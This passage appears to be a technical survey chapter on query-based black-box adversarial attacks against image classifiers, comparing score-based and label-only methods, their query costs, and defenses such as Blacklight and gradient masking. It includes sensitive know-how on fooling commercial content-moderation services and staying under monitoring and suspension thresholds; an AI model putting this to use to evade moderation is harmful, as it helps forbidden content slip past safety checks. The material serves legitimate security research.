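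A targeted attack took far more queries. Chen and colleagues picked a photograph of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed, and tried to make the network classify it as a grand piano. They started with the coarse pattern and refined it twice. The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual refinement, it had still not succeeded after 20,000 rounds.

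Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the number of queries by changing many pixel values together and measuring one slope for the whole group. They formed the groups at random or by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most. With 200 to 800 queries per image, a single step fooled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks up to 90 percent of the time. Repeated steps, with around 8,000 queries in all, raised this to as much as 100 percent. They also attacked a commercial content-moderation model from Clarifai with about 200 queries per image. In the one example they considered suitable to print, the model's label changed from "drug" with a confidence of 0.99 to "safe" with 0.96.

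### Random directions

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixel values at once. The attacker draws m random patterns u₁ to u_m, each with one Gaussian random number per pixel value. He adds each pattern faintly to the image, with strength μ, and records how the margin responds. The estimate of the gradient is

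g = (1/m) Σᵢ [ f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x) ] / μ · uᵢ

The fraction is the slope of the margin along uᵢ. In the sum, a pattern gets a large positive weight if it raises the margin steeply, a negative weight if it lowers the margin, and zero weight if it has no effect. Any single term points mostly in the wrong direction, but the errors are random and tend to cancel, so the average approaches the true gradient as m grows.

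The attacker then takes an ordinary step of projected gradient descent, using g in place of the gradient:

x ← Π( x − α · sign(g) )

The minus sign is there because the attacker wants to lower the margin. Ilyas and colleagues call the method NES, after natural evolution strategies, the source of its estimator. They query each pattern twice, once added to the input and once subtracted from it, to make the estimate less noisy. Since they study targeted attacks, they raise the probability of the target class instead of lowering the margin.

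A rough calculation shows that even a poor estimate of this kind can help. Suppose that the margin for a CIFAR-10 image is equally sensitive to all 3,072 pixel values. With 100 random patterns, or 200 queries, the attacker gets the sign of the slope right for about 57 percent of the values. Shifting every value accordingly lowers the margin by about 14 percent as much as a step with perfect signs would. Using the same 200 queries to find exact slopes for 100 individual values would achieve only about 3 percent. On a 299-by-299 image, however, 100 patterns give the right sign for only 50.8 percent of the values, so the attacker needs many more patterns or many more steps.

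In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested how accurate the gradient's signs must be for an attack to work. They took the true gradient of an ImageNet network, kept a random 20 percent of its signs, and replaced the rest with random signs, which left about 60 percent correct. A single step with an L∞ budget of 0.05 still fooled the network on more than 60 percent of the images.

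With the same budget, NES made Inception-v3 classify photographs as a randomly chosen target class in 99.2 percent of 1,000 attempts. The median attack took 11,550 queries, about 2 percent of the number needed to estimate a single gradient for that network one coordinate at a time. Clarifai charged about $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500 at the time, so a typical attack would have cost around $22 and the single gradient almost $1,300.

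### Using what is known about gradients

NES estimates the gradient without assuming anything about it in advance. *Prior Convictions* proves that NES is almost as good as the best possible estimator under that condition. Any large reduction in queries therefore requires some prior knowledge of the gradient, and Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry found two regularities that an attack can use.

The gradient changes slowly during an attack. Along the path of an NES attack, successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, so an attacker who throws away the old estimate after each step discards useful information. Neighboring pixels also tend to have similar gradient values, just as they tend to have similar colors. The attacker can therefore divide the image into square tiles and estimate one value per tile and color channel.

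Their attack, Bandits, keeps a running guess v of the gradient. The name refers to bandit problems, in which a player learns only the payoff of the move he has made. Each round takes two queries. The attacker draws a random pattern u and forms two slightly different guesses, v + δu and v − δu. He tries a small step from the current image along each guess and reads the scores. Then he shifts v toward the guess that raised the classifier's loss more, in proportion to the difference, and moves the image along the new v. The next round starts from this v, so it uses information from earlier queries.

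On Inception-v3, with an L∞ budget and at most 10,000 queries, the results were as follows:

| Attack | Failures | Average queries, successful attacks | Average queries, images where NES succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, running guess only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandits, running guess and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

In the second row, the running guess used 30 percent fewer queries than NES on the images where NES succeeded. Its average over all its successful attacks is slightly higher than NES's, at 1,781 queries against 1,735, because it also succeeded on harder images, which take more queries.

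An attacker can also save queries by ignoring the size of the slopes, since an attack under an L∞ budget uses only their signs. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) introduces SignHunter, which searches for the signs directly. It starts with an arbitrary plus or minus sign for each pixel value and shifts each value by the full budget in the direction of its sign. It then flips all the signs, then each half, each quarter, and so on down to single values. After each flip it queries the classifier again, and it undoes the flip if the loss falls.

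SignHunter's advantage comes from its early flips, which change many signs at once. Suppose every pixel value matters equally and the starting list of signs is right in its first half and wrong in its second. SignHunter then finds all the correct signs in at most three queries, while flipping the 3,072 signs of a CIFAR-10 image one by one would take 3,073. Real gradients are less regular, and a complete search down to single values takes 8,191 flips for such an image, which is more queries than the two-sided gradient needs. But the attack usually ends long before that. On a standard MNIST network with an L∞ budget of 0.3, it succeeded on every image, after 12 queries on average.

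SignHunter changes every pixel value by the same amount, which puts it at a disadvantage under an L2 budget. With Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's L2 budget of 3 on MNIST, it can shift each of the 784 values by only about 0.1, whereas another attack could change ten of them by 0.9. On ImageNet under L2, Bandits needed fewer queries than SignHunter to reach any success rate above about 35 percent.

### The Square Attack

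Random search does without slopes. The best-known example is the Square Attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which under an L∞ budget works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each color channel up or down by the full budget ε, choosing at random.
2. Pick a random position for a square, with a side length that depends on how long the attack has been running.
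3. For each color channel, choose up or down at random, and set all the pixel values in the square to the original value plus or minus ε.
4. Query the classifier and compute the margin. If it is lower than the lowest margin so far, keep the square. Otherwise restore what was there before.
5. Go back to step 2 until the margin is below zero or the queries run out.

The attack clips values that would fall below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit. All other values are always exactly ε away from the original, so the attack uses its whole perturbation budget from the first query. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this because successful L∞ perturbations usually change nearly every value by either +ε or −ε.

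The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. On ImageNet, they first cover 5 percent of the image, and that share halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. For a 224-by-224 image, the side length falls from 50 pixels to 35, then 25, and eventually 3. Large squares are useful early on, when there is still much to gain from large changes. Later, most large changes would undo earlier progress, so small ones are more likely to help.

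The table traces a short attack with invented margins. The unchanged image has a margin of 6.2.

| Query | Change | Margin | Lowest so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stripes over the whole image | 3.9 | 3.9 | Starting point |
| 2 | 50×50 square, top left | 4.3 | 3.9 | Undo |
| 3 | 50×50 square, center | 2.8 | 2.8 | Keep |
| 4 | 50×50 square, overlapping the last one | 3.1 | 2.8 | Undo |
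| 5 | 50×50 square, lower right | 0.9 | 0.9 | Keep |
| 6 | 50×50 square, right edge | −0.4 | −0.4 | Success |

Query 4's result of 3.1 is lower than the starting value of 3.9, but the query fails because the attacker compares each result with the best one so far.

The shape of the changes matters a great deal. Most image classifiers of the period were convolutional networks, whose first layer looks at the image through small windows, for instance of 3 by 3 pixels. A change has the most effect on a window when it fills the window completely. Sixteen pixels arranged as a 4-by-4 square fill four such windows, while a strip of 2 by 8 pixels fills none. Andriushchenko and colleagues checked the effect of each design choice on the ImageNet network ResNet-50, with a budget of 0.05:

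| Pixels changed in each step | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered, each with its own sign | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Square, each with its own sign | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle, one sign per color | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square, one sign per color | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square, one sign per color | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

All five versions succeeded on every image and used the same scores, so the drop from 401 queries to 73 comes from knowing what kind of pattern disturbs a convolutional network.

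The Square Attack's random starting pattern is enough by itself to fool an undefended classifier on many images. When Suya and colleagues ran the attack on Inception-v3, about 35 percent of the images were misclassified at the first query, before the attacker had received any feedback. On VGG-16, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the attack needed a median of one query. A high success rate against an undefended classifier is therefore weak evidence that scores are useful, unless the comparison leaves out images misclassified at the first query.

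In 2020, the Square Attack clearly beat the earlier attacks on untargeted L∞ tests. These are the figures for Inception-v3, with a budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Failures | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4% | 957 | 218 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |

The Square Attack's lead over Bandits was smaller under L2, where it failed on 7.1 percent of images and Bandits failed on 9.8 percent. Because all the pixel values share an L2 budget, the L2 version of the Square Attack picks two squares in each step, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the freed budget in the other.

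In their survey of work up to 2023, Suya and colleagues still ranked efficient random search as the state of the art for attacks with a fixed budget, though gradient estimation was better at finding the smallest possible perturbation. They also compared the Square Attack with a method based on Bayesian optimization, which models the scores seen so far to choose each query. Such methods are meant for attackers who can make very few queries, but the Square Attack needed fewer queries and less computing time.

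### Order and size

In the traced attack, every decision depends on whether one margin is lower than another. If the classifier had returned 39, 43, 28, 31 and 9 for the first five queries, or any other numbers with the same ranking, the attacker would have kept and undone the same squares. The attacker needs the margin's correct sign only to detect success, which the label also shows. The Square Attack therefore works with the comparison queries that Jamieson and colleagues studied. So does SignHunter, although Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly present it as a way of estimating the gradient.

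Estimators such as NES also need the size of the differences. If one random pattern lowers the margin by 0.30 and another by 0.01, the formula gives the first thirty times the weight of the second. An attacker who knew only that both lower the margin would have to weight them equally and would get a worse direction from the same number of queries.

The two kinds of attack also change pixel values by different amounts, which matters when the scores are rounded or noisy. ZOO changes a pixel value by 0.0001 in each direction, so the two scores may differ only in their last decimals. The Square Attack, with a budget of 0.05, starts by changing thousands of pixel values by 0.1 each, and the effect on the margin is much easier to see. Noise strong enough to reverse the order of two margins can still mislead the Square Attack, and some defenses that randomize scores are designed to do this.

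### Help from a local model

An attacker who also has local models can compute exact gradients on them without querying the target. The attacker can combine these models with the target's scores in two simple ways.

An attacker can use his own local models to find a starting point. He makes an image that is adversarial for them and tries it on the target. If it works, the attack has taken one query. If it doesn't, he starts a score-based attack from that image. He can also use the local models to choose search directions. He derives the patterns uᵢ from their gradients instead of drawing them completely at random, because such patterns are more likely than random noise to affect the target. The target's scores then show which directions work and how well.

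Tashiro, Song and Ermon's 2020 attack, ODS-RGF, takes the second route. RGF is a random-direction estimator like the one above, and ODS supplies it with varied gradients from local models. Tashiro et al. found that ODS-RGF needed fewer queries than the plain Square Attack, which uses no local models.

Suya and colleagues repeated this comparison and added a third attack. All the attackers had the same four local models. The new attack, Hybrid-Square, is a simple combination that makes adversarial images on the local models and runs the Square Attack only on those that fail to fool the target.

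| Attack | Use of the four local models | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Directions | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Starting images | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF leads the Square Attack in the first two rows because of its local models rather than a more efficient use of scores. The third row reverses the ranking, with a tenth of ODS-RGF's queries and a higher success rate, which shows that ODS-RGF did not make the best use of the local models either.

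The average of 117 queries also suggests that the scores contributed little to most of these successes. If the images that failed to transfer had each taken 2,317 queries, they could have made up only about 5 percent of the total. For the rest, the attacker would have fooled the classifier with the first image he sent, which required no scores. He needed the scores only for the images that failed to transfer, and using them raised the success rate to 100 percent.

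## Attacks that see only the top scores or the label

An attacker who can read scores can also ignore them, so the benefit of access to scores should be measured against the best attack that doesn't use them. When the attacker can query the target, that comparison is with a label-only attack. In 2020, the best label-only attack needed about eight times as many queries as the score-based Square Attack to fool an undefended ImageNet classifier. By 2026, the factor was between two and three, at least when any wrong class counted as success.

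Near the original image, small improvements don't change the label, so most label-only attacks start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, however different it looks. The attacker moves this image toward the original while keeping it misclassified. The perturbation is far too large at first, and the attack succeeds once it shrinks to within the budget. In an untargeted attack, the starting image can be the original mixed with enough random noise to change its label. In a targeted attack, it is usually an ordinary photograph of the target class.

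*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of attacks made without access to the model's weights, calls Brendel, Rauber and Bethge's Boundary Attack the first prominent label-only attack. The attack tries a small random step that brings the image closer to the original, queries the classifier, and keeps the step if the label is still wrong. Otherwise it discards the step and draws another. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) notes that discarding these steps wastes information, since each one shows that the boundary lies between two known points.

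### The cost of finding the boundary

Suppose the classifier labels the original image correctly and a noisy version incorrectly. The label changes somewhere on the straight line between them, and the attacker can find the place by binary search. If the label at the midpoint is wrong, the boundary lies between the midpoint and the original; otherwise it lies in the other half. Each query halves the interval, so locating the boundary to within a fraction θ of the line takes log₂(1/θ) queries, rounded up.

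| Precision, as a fraction of the line | Queries |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 14 |
| 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ (HopSkipJump, L2, CIFAR-10) | 18 |
| 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ (HopSkipJump, L2, 224×224 color image) | 26 |

Measuring the distance to the decision boundary ten times more precisely takes only three or four more queries. An attack uses many queries when it measures that distance in hundreds of directions, because each direction requires a new search.

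### HopSkipJump

HopSkipJump uses the boundary as a place to measure the gradient. On the boundary, about half of all small random changes tip the image one way and half the other, so each label carries close to a full bit of information. The attack repeats three steps:

1. Search the line between the current misclassified image and the original for the boundary, and stop just on the misclassified side.
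2. Add B faint random patterns to this image, one at a time, and use the resulting labels to estimate which direction leads most directly into the misclassified region.
3. Move the image in that direction. Start with a step equal to the current distance from the original divided by √t, where t is the number of the round, and halve it until the classifier mislabels the result.

The third step moves the image away from the boundary, and often farther from the original too. The next binary search moves it straight back toward the original until it meets the boundary at a different point, which is normally closer to the original than the last one. The process settles where the line to the original is perpendicular to the boundary. That point may be the closest only among nearby boundary points, and Chen, Jordan and Wainwright warn that a targeted attack starting from an arbitrary photograph can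 get stuck at a bad local minimum.

The estimate in the second step is

ĝ = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

where u_b is a random pattern of length 1, δ is its strength, and φ is +1 if the classifier mislabels the image and −1 if it doesn't. Patterns that lead to a wrong label count positively and the others negatively. As in NES, the errors of single patterns tend to cancel in the sum. For a point exactly on the boundary, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that the direction of the average estimate approaches that of the true gradient as δ goes to zero.

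However, δ can't be too small, because the binary search never ends exactly on the boundary. In d dimensions, a random pattern is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so a pattern of strength δ typically moves the image only about δ/√d toward or away from the boundary. If the image is farther from the boundary than that, nearly all the labels are the same. HopSkipJump sets δ to the distance from the original image divided by d, so for L2 attacks the search must be accurate to about 1/d^1.5 of that distance. The two very small fractions in the table come from this requirement.

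The labels will still be somewhat uneven, so the attacker subtracts the average of φ from every answer. If 60 of 100 patterns give a wrong label, the average is 0.2, so the 60 count as 0.8 each and the other 40 as −1.2 each. This keeps the surplus of positive answers from adding noise to the estimate.

Such faint patterns suit an experiment in which the attacker can feed the network any numbers. On a 32-by-32 color image, they change a typical pixel value by less than a hundred-thousandth, while an ordinary image file stores only 256 levels per value. An attacker who has to upload files would need much stronger patterns, which would make the estimate less accurate where the boundary curves.

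The estimate uses most of the queries. Round t uses 100√t patterns, so five rounds on CIFAR-10 take about 840 queries for the estimates and 90 for the binary searches. A budget of 10,000 queries allows about 26 rounds.

How much worse is the estimate than one made from scores? A formula by Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, gives an answer. If the attacker learns only the sign of the slope along q mutually perpendicular random patterns, the squared cosine between his estimate and the true gradient is on average

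[ 1 + (2/π)(q − 1) ] / d

With the exact slopes along the same q patterns, the squared cosine would be q/d. For a CIFAR-10 image and 100 patterns, the cosine is about 0.14 with labels only and 0.18 with exact slopes. The label-only attacker would need 157 patterns to match an attacker with exact slopes and 100 patterns, provided the image is exactly on a locally flat boundary. The label-only attacker must also start far from the original image and return to the boundary after every step.

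Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared the attacks by median L2 perturbation after a given number of queries. These are their results for residual networks:

| Test | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, any wrong class | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
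| ImageNet, any wrong class | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, chosen class | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| ImageNet, chosen class | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

On CIFAR-10, targeted HopSkipJump matched Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the model's weights, after 5,000 to 10,000 queries, but on ImageNet it was still well behind after 25,000. With enough queries, an attacker who sees only labels can do nearly as well on small images as one who has the weights, but large images and chosen target classes require many more queries.

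### RayS

Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, dropped gradient estimation altogether. Like the Square Attack, RayS shifts every pixel value up or down by the same amount, so it considers only directions made of plus and minus signs. For each such direction d, there is a smallest radius g(d) at which adding that amount, with those signs, changes the label. The attack looks for a direction whose radius is within the budget:

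1. Start with a plus sign for every pixel value.
2. Flip all the signs in one block of the image.
3. Query the new direction at the best radius found so far. If the label is still correct, undo the flip.
4. If the label is wrong, the new direction is better. Find its radius by binary search and keep it.
5. After trying every block, cut the image into twice as many blocks and continue.

Suppose the best radius so far is 0.30. The attacker flips the signs in the top half of the image, queries at 0.30 and gets "cat", so he undoes the flip. He then flips the bottom half and gets "dog". A binary search between 0 and 0.30 to a precision of 0.001 takes nine more queries and finds a radius of, say, 0.21, which becomes the new best radius. Each failed flip uses one query, and the attacker runs a binary search only when a flip succeeds.

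With the check in step 3, a label-only attacker can use a single label to determine whether a new direction has a smaller radius than the old one. RayS can therefore search much as SignHunter does, using the distance to the boundary instead of the margin. The check can miss an improvement if a direction passes into another class and back out before reaching the best radius.

With an L∞ budget of 0.05 and 10,000 queries, RayS fooled the ImageNet network ResNet-50 on 99.8 percent of 1,000 images, while HopSkipJump fooled it on 19.9 percent. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with HopSkipJump's own paper, which reported a median L∞ perturbation of 0.017 on a ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, so more than half the images would have been within the budget. Later tests by other researchers agree with the low figure, so the discrepancy may come from a difference in implementation or in the choice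 of images (HopSkipJump's original test used only 100, from ten classes). The 19.9 percent is therefore a doubtful measure of what the method can do. On CIFAR-10, both attacks succeeded on more than 99 percent of images, and RayS's median query count was half that of HopSkipJump.

### The strongest label-only attacks of 2025 and 2026

RayS starts in a poor direction, since brightening every pixel equally has little effect on a modern network. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, measured how far an image has to move in this direction before its label changes. The median distance on ResNet-50 was 0.53, more than half the full range of a pixel value. Their attack, DPAttack, uses the image to choose a starting direction without any queries. It splits the image into small square blocks, breaks each block into spatial frequencies,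 and measures how much each frequency varies from block to block. Then it adds random noise to each frequency in proportion to this variation, and keeps only the sign of the resulting change at each pixel. The median distance in the direction this produces was 0.069, not far above the usual budget of 0.05.

DPAttack also divides the image differently from RayS. Its starting pattern consists of runs of neighboring values with the same sign, which RayS's equal blocks would split. DPAttack therefore flips whole runs, starting with large groups of runs and moving to smaller ones.

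The three attacks below all target an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an L∞ budget of 0.05. The figures come from three papers that used different samples of images, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS (2020) | Label | 99.8% | 574 | 296 |
| DPAttack (2026) | Label | 100% | 180 | 39 |
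| Square Attack (2019) | Scores | 100% | 73 | 11 |

Much of the improvement came from a better guess about which patterns mislead image classifiers, the same kind of knowledge that the Square Attack builds into its stripes and squares. Access to scores still saves queries, but against an easy target the saving is now only about a hundred. The label-only attacks differ most when queries are scarce. On ResNet-50, DPAttack had succeeded on 66 percent of images after 100 queries and RayS on 25 percent; after 1,000 queries, the rates were 97.5 and 89.5 percent. ResNet-50 is an old and fairly fragile network. Against a large CLIP model, which learned from images paired with text, DPAttack succeeded on 78.5 percent of images after 1,000 queries.

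Liu and colleagues also tested DPAttack on four commercial image-labeling services, from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu. With the same budget of 0.05, it changed the top label on 75 to 100 percent of images, depending on the service, and successful attacks took about 20 queries on average. Hiding scores therefore gives a provider little protection against an attacker who will accept any wrong label.

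Under L2, the aim is usually to find the smallest perturbation. Xu and colleagues treat the distance to the boundary as a function of the direction and add momentum to the search by estimating the slope a little ahead of the current direction, along the path of recent moves. If the function is smooth and convex, the error of an idealized version of their attack, ARS-OPT, falls as 1/T² with the number of rounds T. Their bound for the older Sign-OPT, which lacks momentum, falls only as (ln T)/T.

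Real classifiers don't satisfy the convexity condition, and momentum by itself gave mixed results. After 10,000 queries in an untargeted attack on an ImageNet Swin Transformer, the average perturbation was 7.21 for ARS-OPT and 9.90 for Sign-OPT. On the older Inception-v4, Sign-OPT did better, averaging 8.79 to ARS-OPT's 9.30. Reducing the number of unknowns helped much more. When ARS-OPT drew its random patterns on a coarse grid of 56 by 56 pixels, the average fell to 3.99 on the Swin Transformer and 3.92 on Inception-v4. HopSkipJump averaged 10.64 and 11.65 on the same two models. Gradients from two local models lowered the averages further, to 3.23 and 3.05, although an attacker with local models has more information than labels alone.

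Targeted attacks remain much harder with labels alone. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain part of the reason in *GuidedRay*. Nearly any direction eventually leads to some wrong class, which is enough for an untargeted attack, but few directions lead to one particular class among a thousand. Using the signs of the difference between the original image and a photograph of the target class improves the chance of reaching that class, but the chance is still low because the signs discard the sizes of the differences. On ImageNet, such a direction reached the target class at some radius 10 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent when the signs came from a photograph of an unrelated class.

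GuidedRay therefore generates many candidates. It rotates, crops, recolors or adds noise to the target photograph, takes the signs, and spends one query on each candidate. Once it finds a direction that works, it refines it as RayS does. These are the success rates after 5,000 queries, with one photograph of the target class:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, budget 0.03 | ImageNet, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
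| RayS (no target photograph) | 38.9% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 51.8% | 35.5% |
| GuidedRay | 81.0% | 40.2% |

When GuidedRay could choose from 30 photographs of the target class, its success rate on ImageNet rose to 77.4 percent. That result used a perturbation budget of 0.2, which is four times the usual 0.05 and produces changes that anyone would notice. In 2018, NES with access to scores almost always reached a chosen class at 0.05, although it typically took more than twice as many queries as GuidedRay was allowed.

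### When only the top scores are visible

In a targeted top-k attack, the attacker can't see the target class's score unless that class is in the top k. In 2018 Ilyas and colleagues got around this with their partial-information attack. It starts from a photograph of the target class, as label-only attacks do, so the target's score is visible from the first query. The attacker then alternates between moving the photograph as close to the original image as he can without the target class dropping out of the top k, and using NES gradient estimates to raise the target's score again. The attack succeeds when the image is within the perturbation budget and the target class ranks first.

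For classifiers that return only a label, Ilyas and colleagues constructed a substitute score. The attacker adds random noise to many copies of the image and measures the fraction that the classifier assigns to the target class. If it assigns 60 of 100 copies to that class, the score is 0.6. An accurate score takes many queries. Near 0.5, the standard error is 0.05 with 100 copies, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 2,500 queries. A service that returns confidence values gives a far more precise number with every query.

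It is surprising, then, how little attackers have been able to do with a single confidence value. Suya and colleagues tested targeted attacks on a classifier that returned only the winning class and its confidence, with up to 100,000 queries per image. They compared three attacks:

- NES in its top-k form, the partial-information attack.
- A version of the Square Attack that they adapted themselves. It starts from a photograph of the target class and moves toward the original whenever the target's score is good enough. A fixed standard for "good enough", as in NES, made the attack even less effective, so their version halves the standard after ten failures in a row.
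- SignFlip, a label-only attack that ignores the confidence. It shrinks the perturbation a little at a time, flips the signs of a few randomly chosen values, and keeps the result if the label is still the target class.

The adapted Square Attack clearly beat NES as the number of queries grew, and its success rate passed 30 percent. But SignFlip outperformed both over most of the query range, even though it used less information than either.

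An attacker who sees the top-1 confidence also sees the label and can run SignFlip, so the best possible attack with top-1 confidence is at least as good as the best label-only attack. The experiment measures the state of the art in 2023, when researchers had spent years improving label-only attacks and almost no time on top-k attacks.

Top-1 confidence may also help so little because it becomes informative as the image nears the decision boundary, where labels are informative too. With k equal to 1, the target class has to stay in first place throughout the attack. It starts with a wide lead and a confidence close to 1, where the softmax is saturated and hides most changes.

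Suya and colleagues also report that, with a limit of 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded about 20 percent of the time, while attacks that saw the full list of scores almost always succeeded. They don't say outright that both figures are for targeted attacks, but the context implies it, and RayS's untargeted results would make no sense otherwise. GuidedRay has since improved on the older label-only attacks, but nobody has repeated the comparison with it. Full scores still help much more in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones, but nobody knows how much of this advantage the top five or ten scores would preserve.

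### Why the number of queries matters

Running 10,000 queries takes a few minutes of computing in an experiment, but doing so against a real service takes longer, costs money and leaves a record.

Rate limits are the weakest obstacle. When Chen, Jordan and Wainwright wrote, Google's Cloud Vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, enough for 10,000 queries in under six minutes or 100,000 in under an hour. The limit matters more to an attacker who wants to alter many images, since a thousand images at 10,000 queries each would take almost four days.

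Prices have a similar effect. Clarifai charged $2.40 per thousand queries in 2018. At that price, an attack with 100,000 queries costs $240, RayS's average of 574 costs $1.38, and the 20 or so that DPAttack needed on commercial services cost about five cents. The attacker's own computer can also be the bottleneck. Suya and colleagues compared RayS with a label-only attack based on Bayesian optimization, which uses a lot of computation to choose each query. The Bayesian attack succeeded more often when queries were few, but RayS did far better when both had the same running time.

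Monitoring is a more serious obstacle, because all these attacks send long series of nearly identical images, and ordinary customers rarely do. Blacklight, a defense of this kind, reduces every incoming image to a set of hashes and flags a query that shares too many of them with earlier ones. Liu and colleagues ran it in front of an ImageNet classifier and allowed each attack up to 100 queries:

| Attack | Runs flagged | Average queries before the flag |
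|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 9 |
| RayS | 100% | 5 |
| ADBA, a successor to RayS | 100% | 2 |
| DPAttack | 76.5% | 20 |

Only DPAttack succeeded, on 24.5 percent of images. That is almost the same as the share of runs that Blacklight failed to flag, so the attack seems to have succeeded mainly by finishing before Blacklight flagged it. The tested attacks do not account for monitoring, and the rates would not hold for an attacker who adapts to it.

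Blacklight examines only the queries a customer sends, so an attacker who sees scores faces the same check as one who sees only labels. Scores give an advantage only if they let the attacker finish in fewer queries. Against a monitor that reacts within ten or twenty queries, cutting the median from 39 queries to 11 could matter more than cutting it from 10,000 to 3,000.

Queries also differ in risk when the classifier is used to catch forbidden content, because a moderation service may suspend an account that keeps uploading images it flags as forbidden. An attacker who starts with such an image and runs the Square Attack gets the forbidden label on every query except the last. HopSkipJump searches along the boundary, so about half of its queries get the harmless label. If the service closes accounts after 50 flagged images, the Square Attack has to finish in about 50 queries, while HopSkipJump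 gets about 100. HopSkipJump can't complete even one full round in 100 queries, so the Square Attack is still the better choice, but its advantage is smaller than it appears from the total number of queries.

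## Defenses that hide gradients, and why reading outputs defeats them

Many defenses of the late 2010s relied on gradient masking, which made the gradients useless to an attacker but left the adversarial examples in place. Defensive distillation masked gradients because of the limits of 32-bit arithmetic. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies three ways that newer defenses mask gradients by design.

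### Three ways to spoil a gradient

Suppose an attacker can change one pixel value by x, and the undefended classifier's margin is 1.5 − 20x. The derivative is −20 everywhere, so the attacker raises the pixel value, and the label flips once x passes 0.075.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some operation in the classifier has no useful derivative. Suppose the owner rounds the pixel value to the nearest 0.01 before classifying the image. The margin becomes a staircase that drops by 0.2 between steps. Its derivative is 0 on each step and undefined at the edges, so the gradient gives no direction, even though the label still flips at the same place.

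Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the classifier. Suppose the owner tosses a coin for each query and uses a margin of 1.5 − 50x for heads and 1.5 + 10x for tails. The average margin is still 1.5 − 20x, but the derivative on any single query is either −50 or +10. An attacker who follows only the sign of that derivative goes the wrong way half the time and makes no progress on average.

Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defense feeds its own output back in many times. Suppose the owner cleans a pixel value v by replacing it with 3v² − 2v³ eight times in a row. Values below 0.5 end up near 0 and values above 0.5 end up near 1. The derivative of the whole chain is the product of the derivatives of the eight passes, about 3 × 10⁻⁷ for v = 0.4. At exactly 0.5, each pass multiplies the derivative by 1.5, so after 50 passes it exceeds 600 million.

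Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defenses at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to withstand an attacker with the model's weights but had no mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The team's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

| Defense | How it works | Masking | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of 0s and 1s | Shattered | 0% |
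| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects attacks by an input's distance from its neighbors | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random neurons | Stochastic | 0% |
| Randomization | Resizes and pads the image at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Shifts the image toward more probable images | Vanishing | 9% |
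| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with one from a generative model | Vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on attacked images | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on attacks made for an earlier network | None | 15% |

The datasets and perturbation budgets differ, so the table can't be used to rank the defenses. The attacks also used the classifiers' weights. Against JPEG compression, for example, Athalye and colleagues ran the real defense on the forward pass but computed the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged. The attacks' success shows that adversarial examples existed, but not whether an attacker without the weights could have found them.

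### Measuring over a distance

On the staircase, an attacker who reads scores can query x = 0.03 and x = −0.03 and get margins of 0.9 and 2.1. The difference of −1.2 over a distance of 0.06 gives the original slope of −20. If he queries at ±0.001, both margins are 1.5 and he learns nothing. ZOO would usually fail here because its steps are 0.0001, while the Square Attack changes each value by its full budget, so the margin would change.

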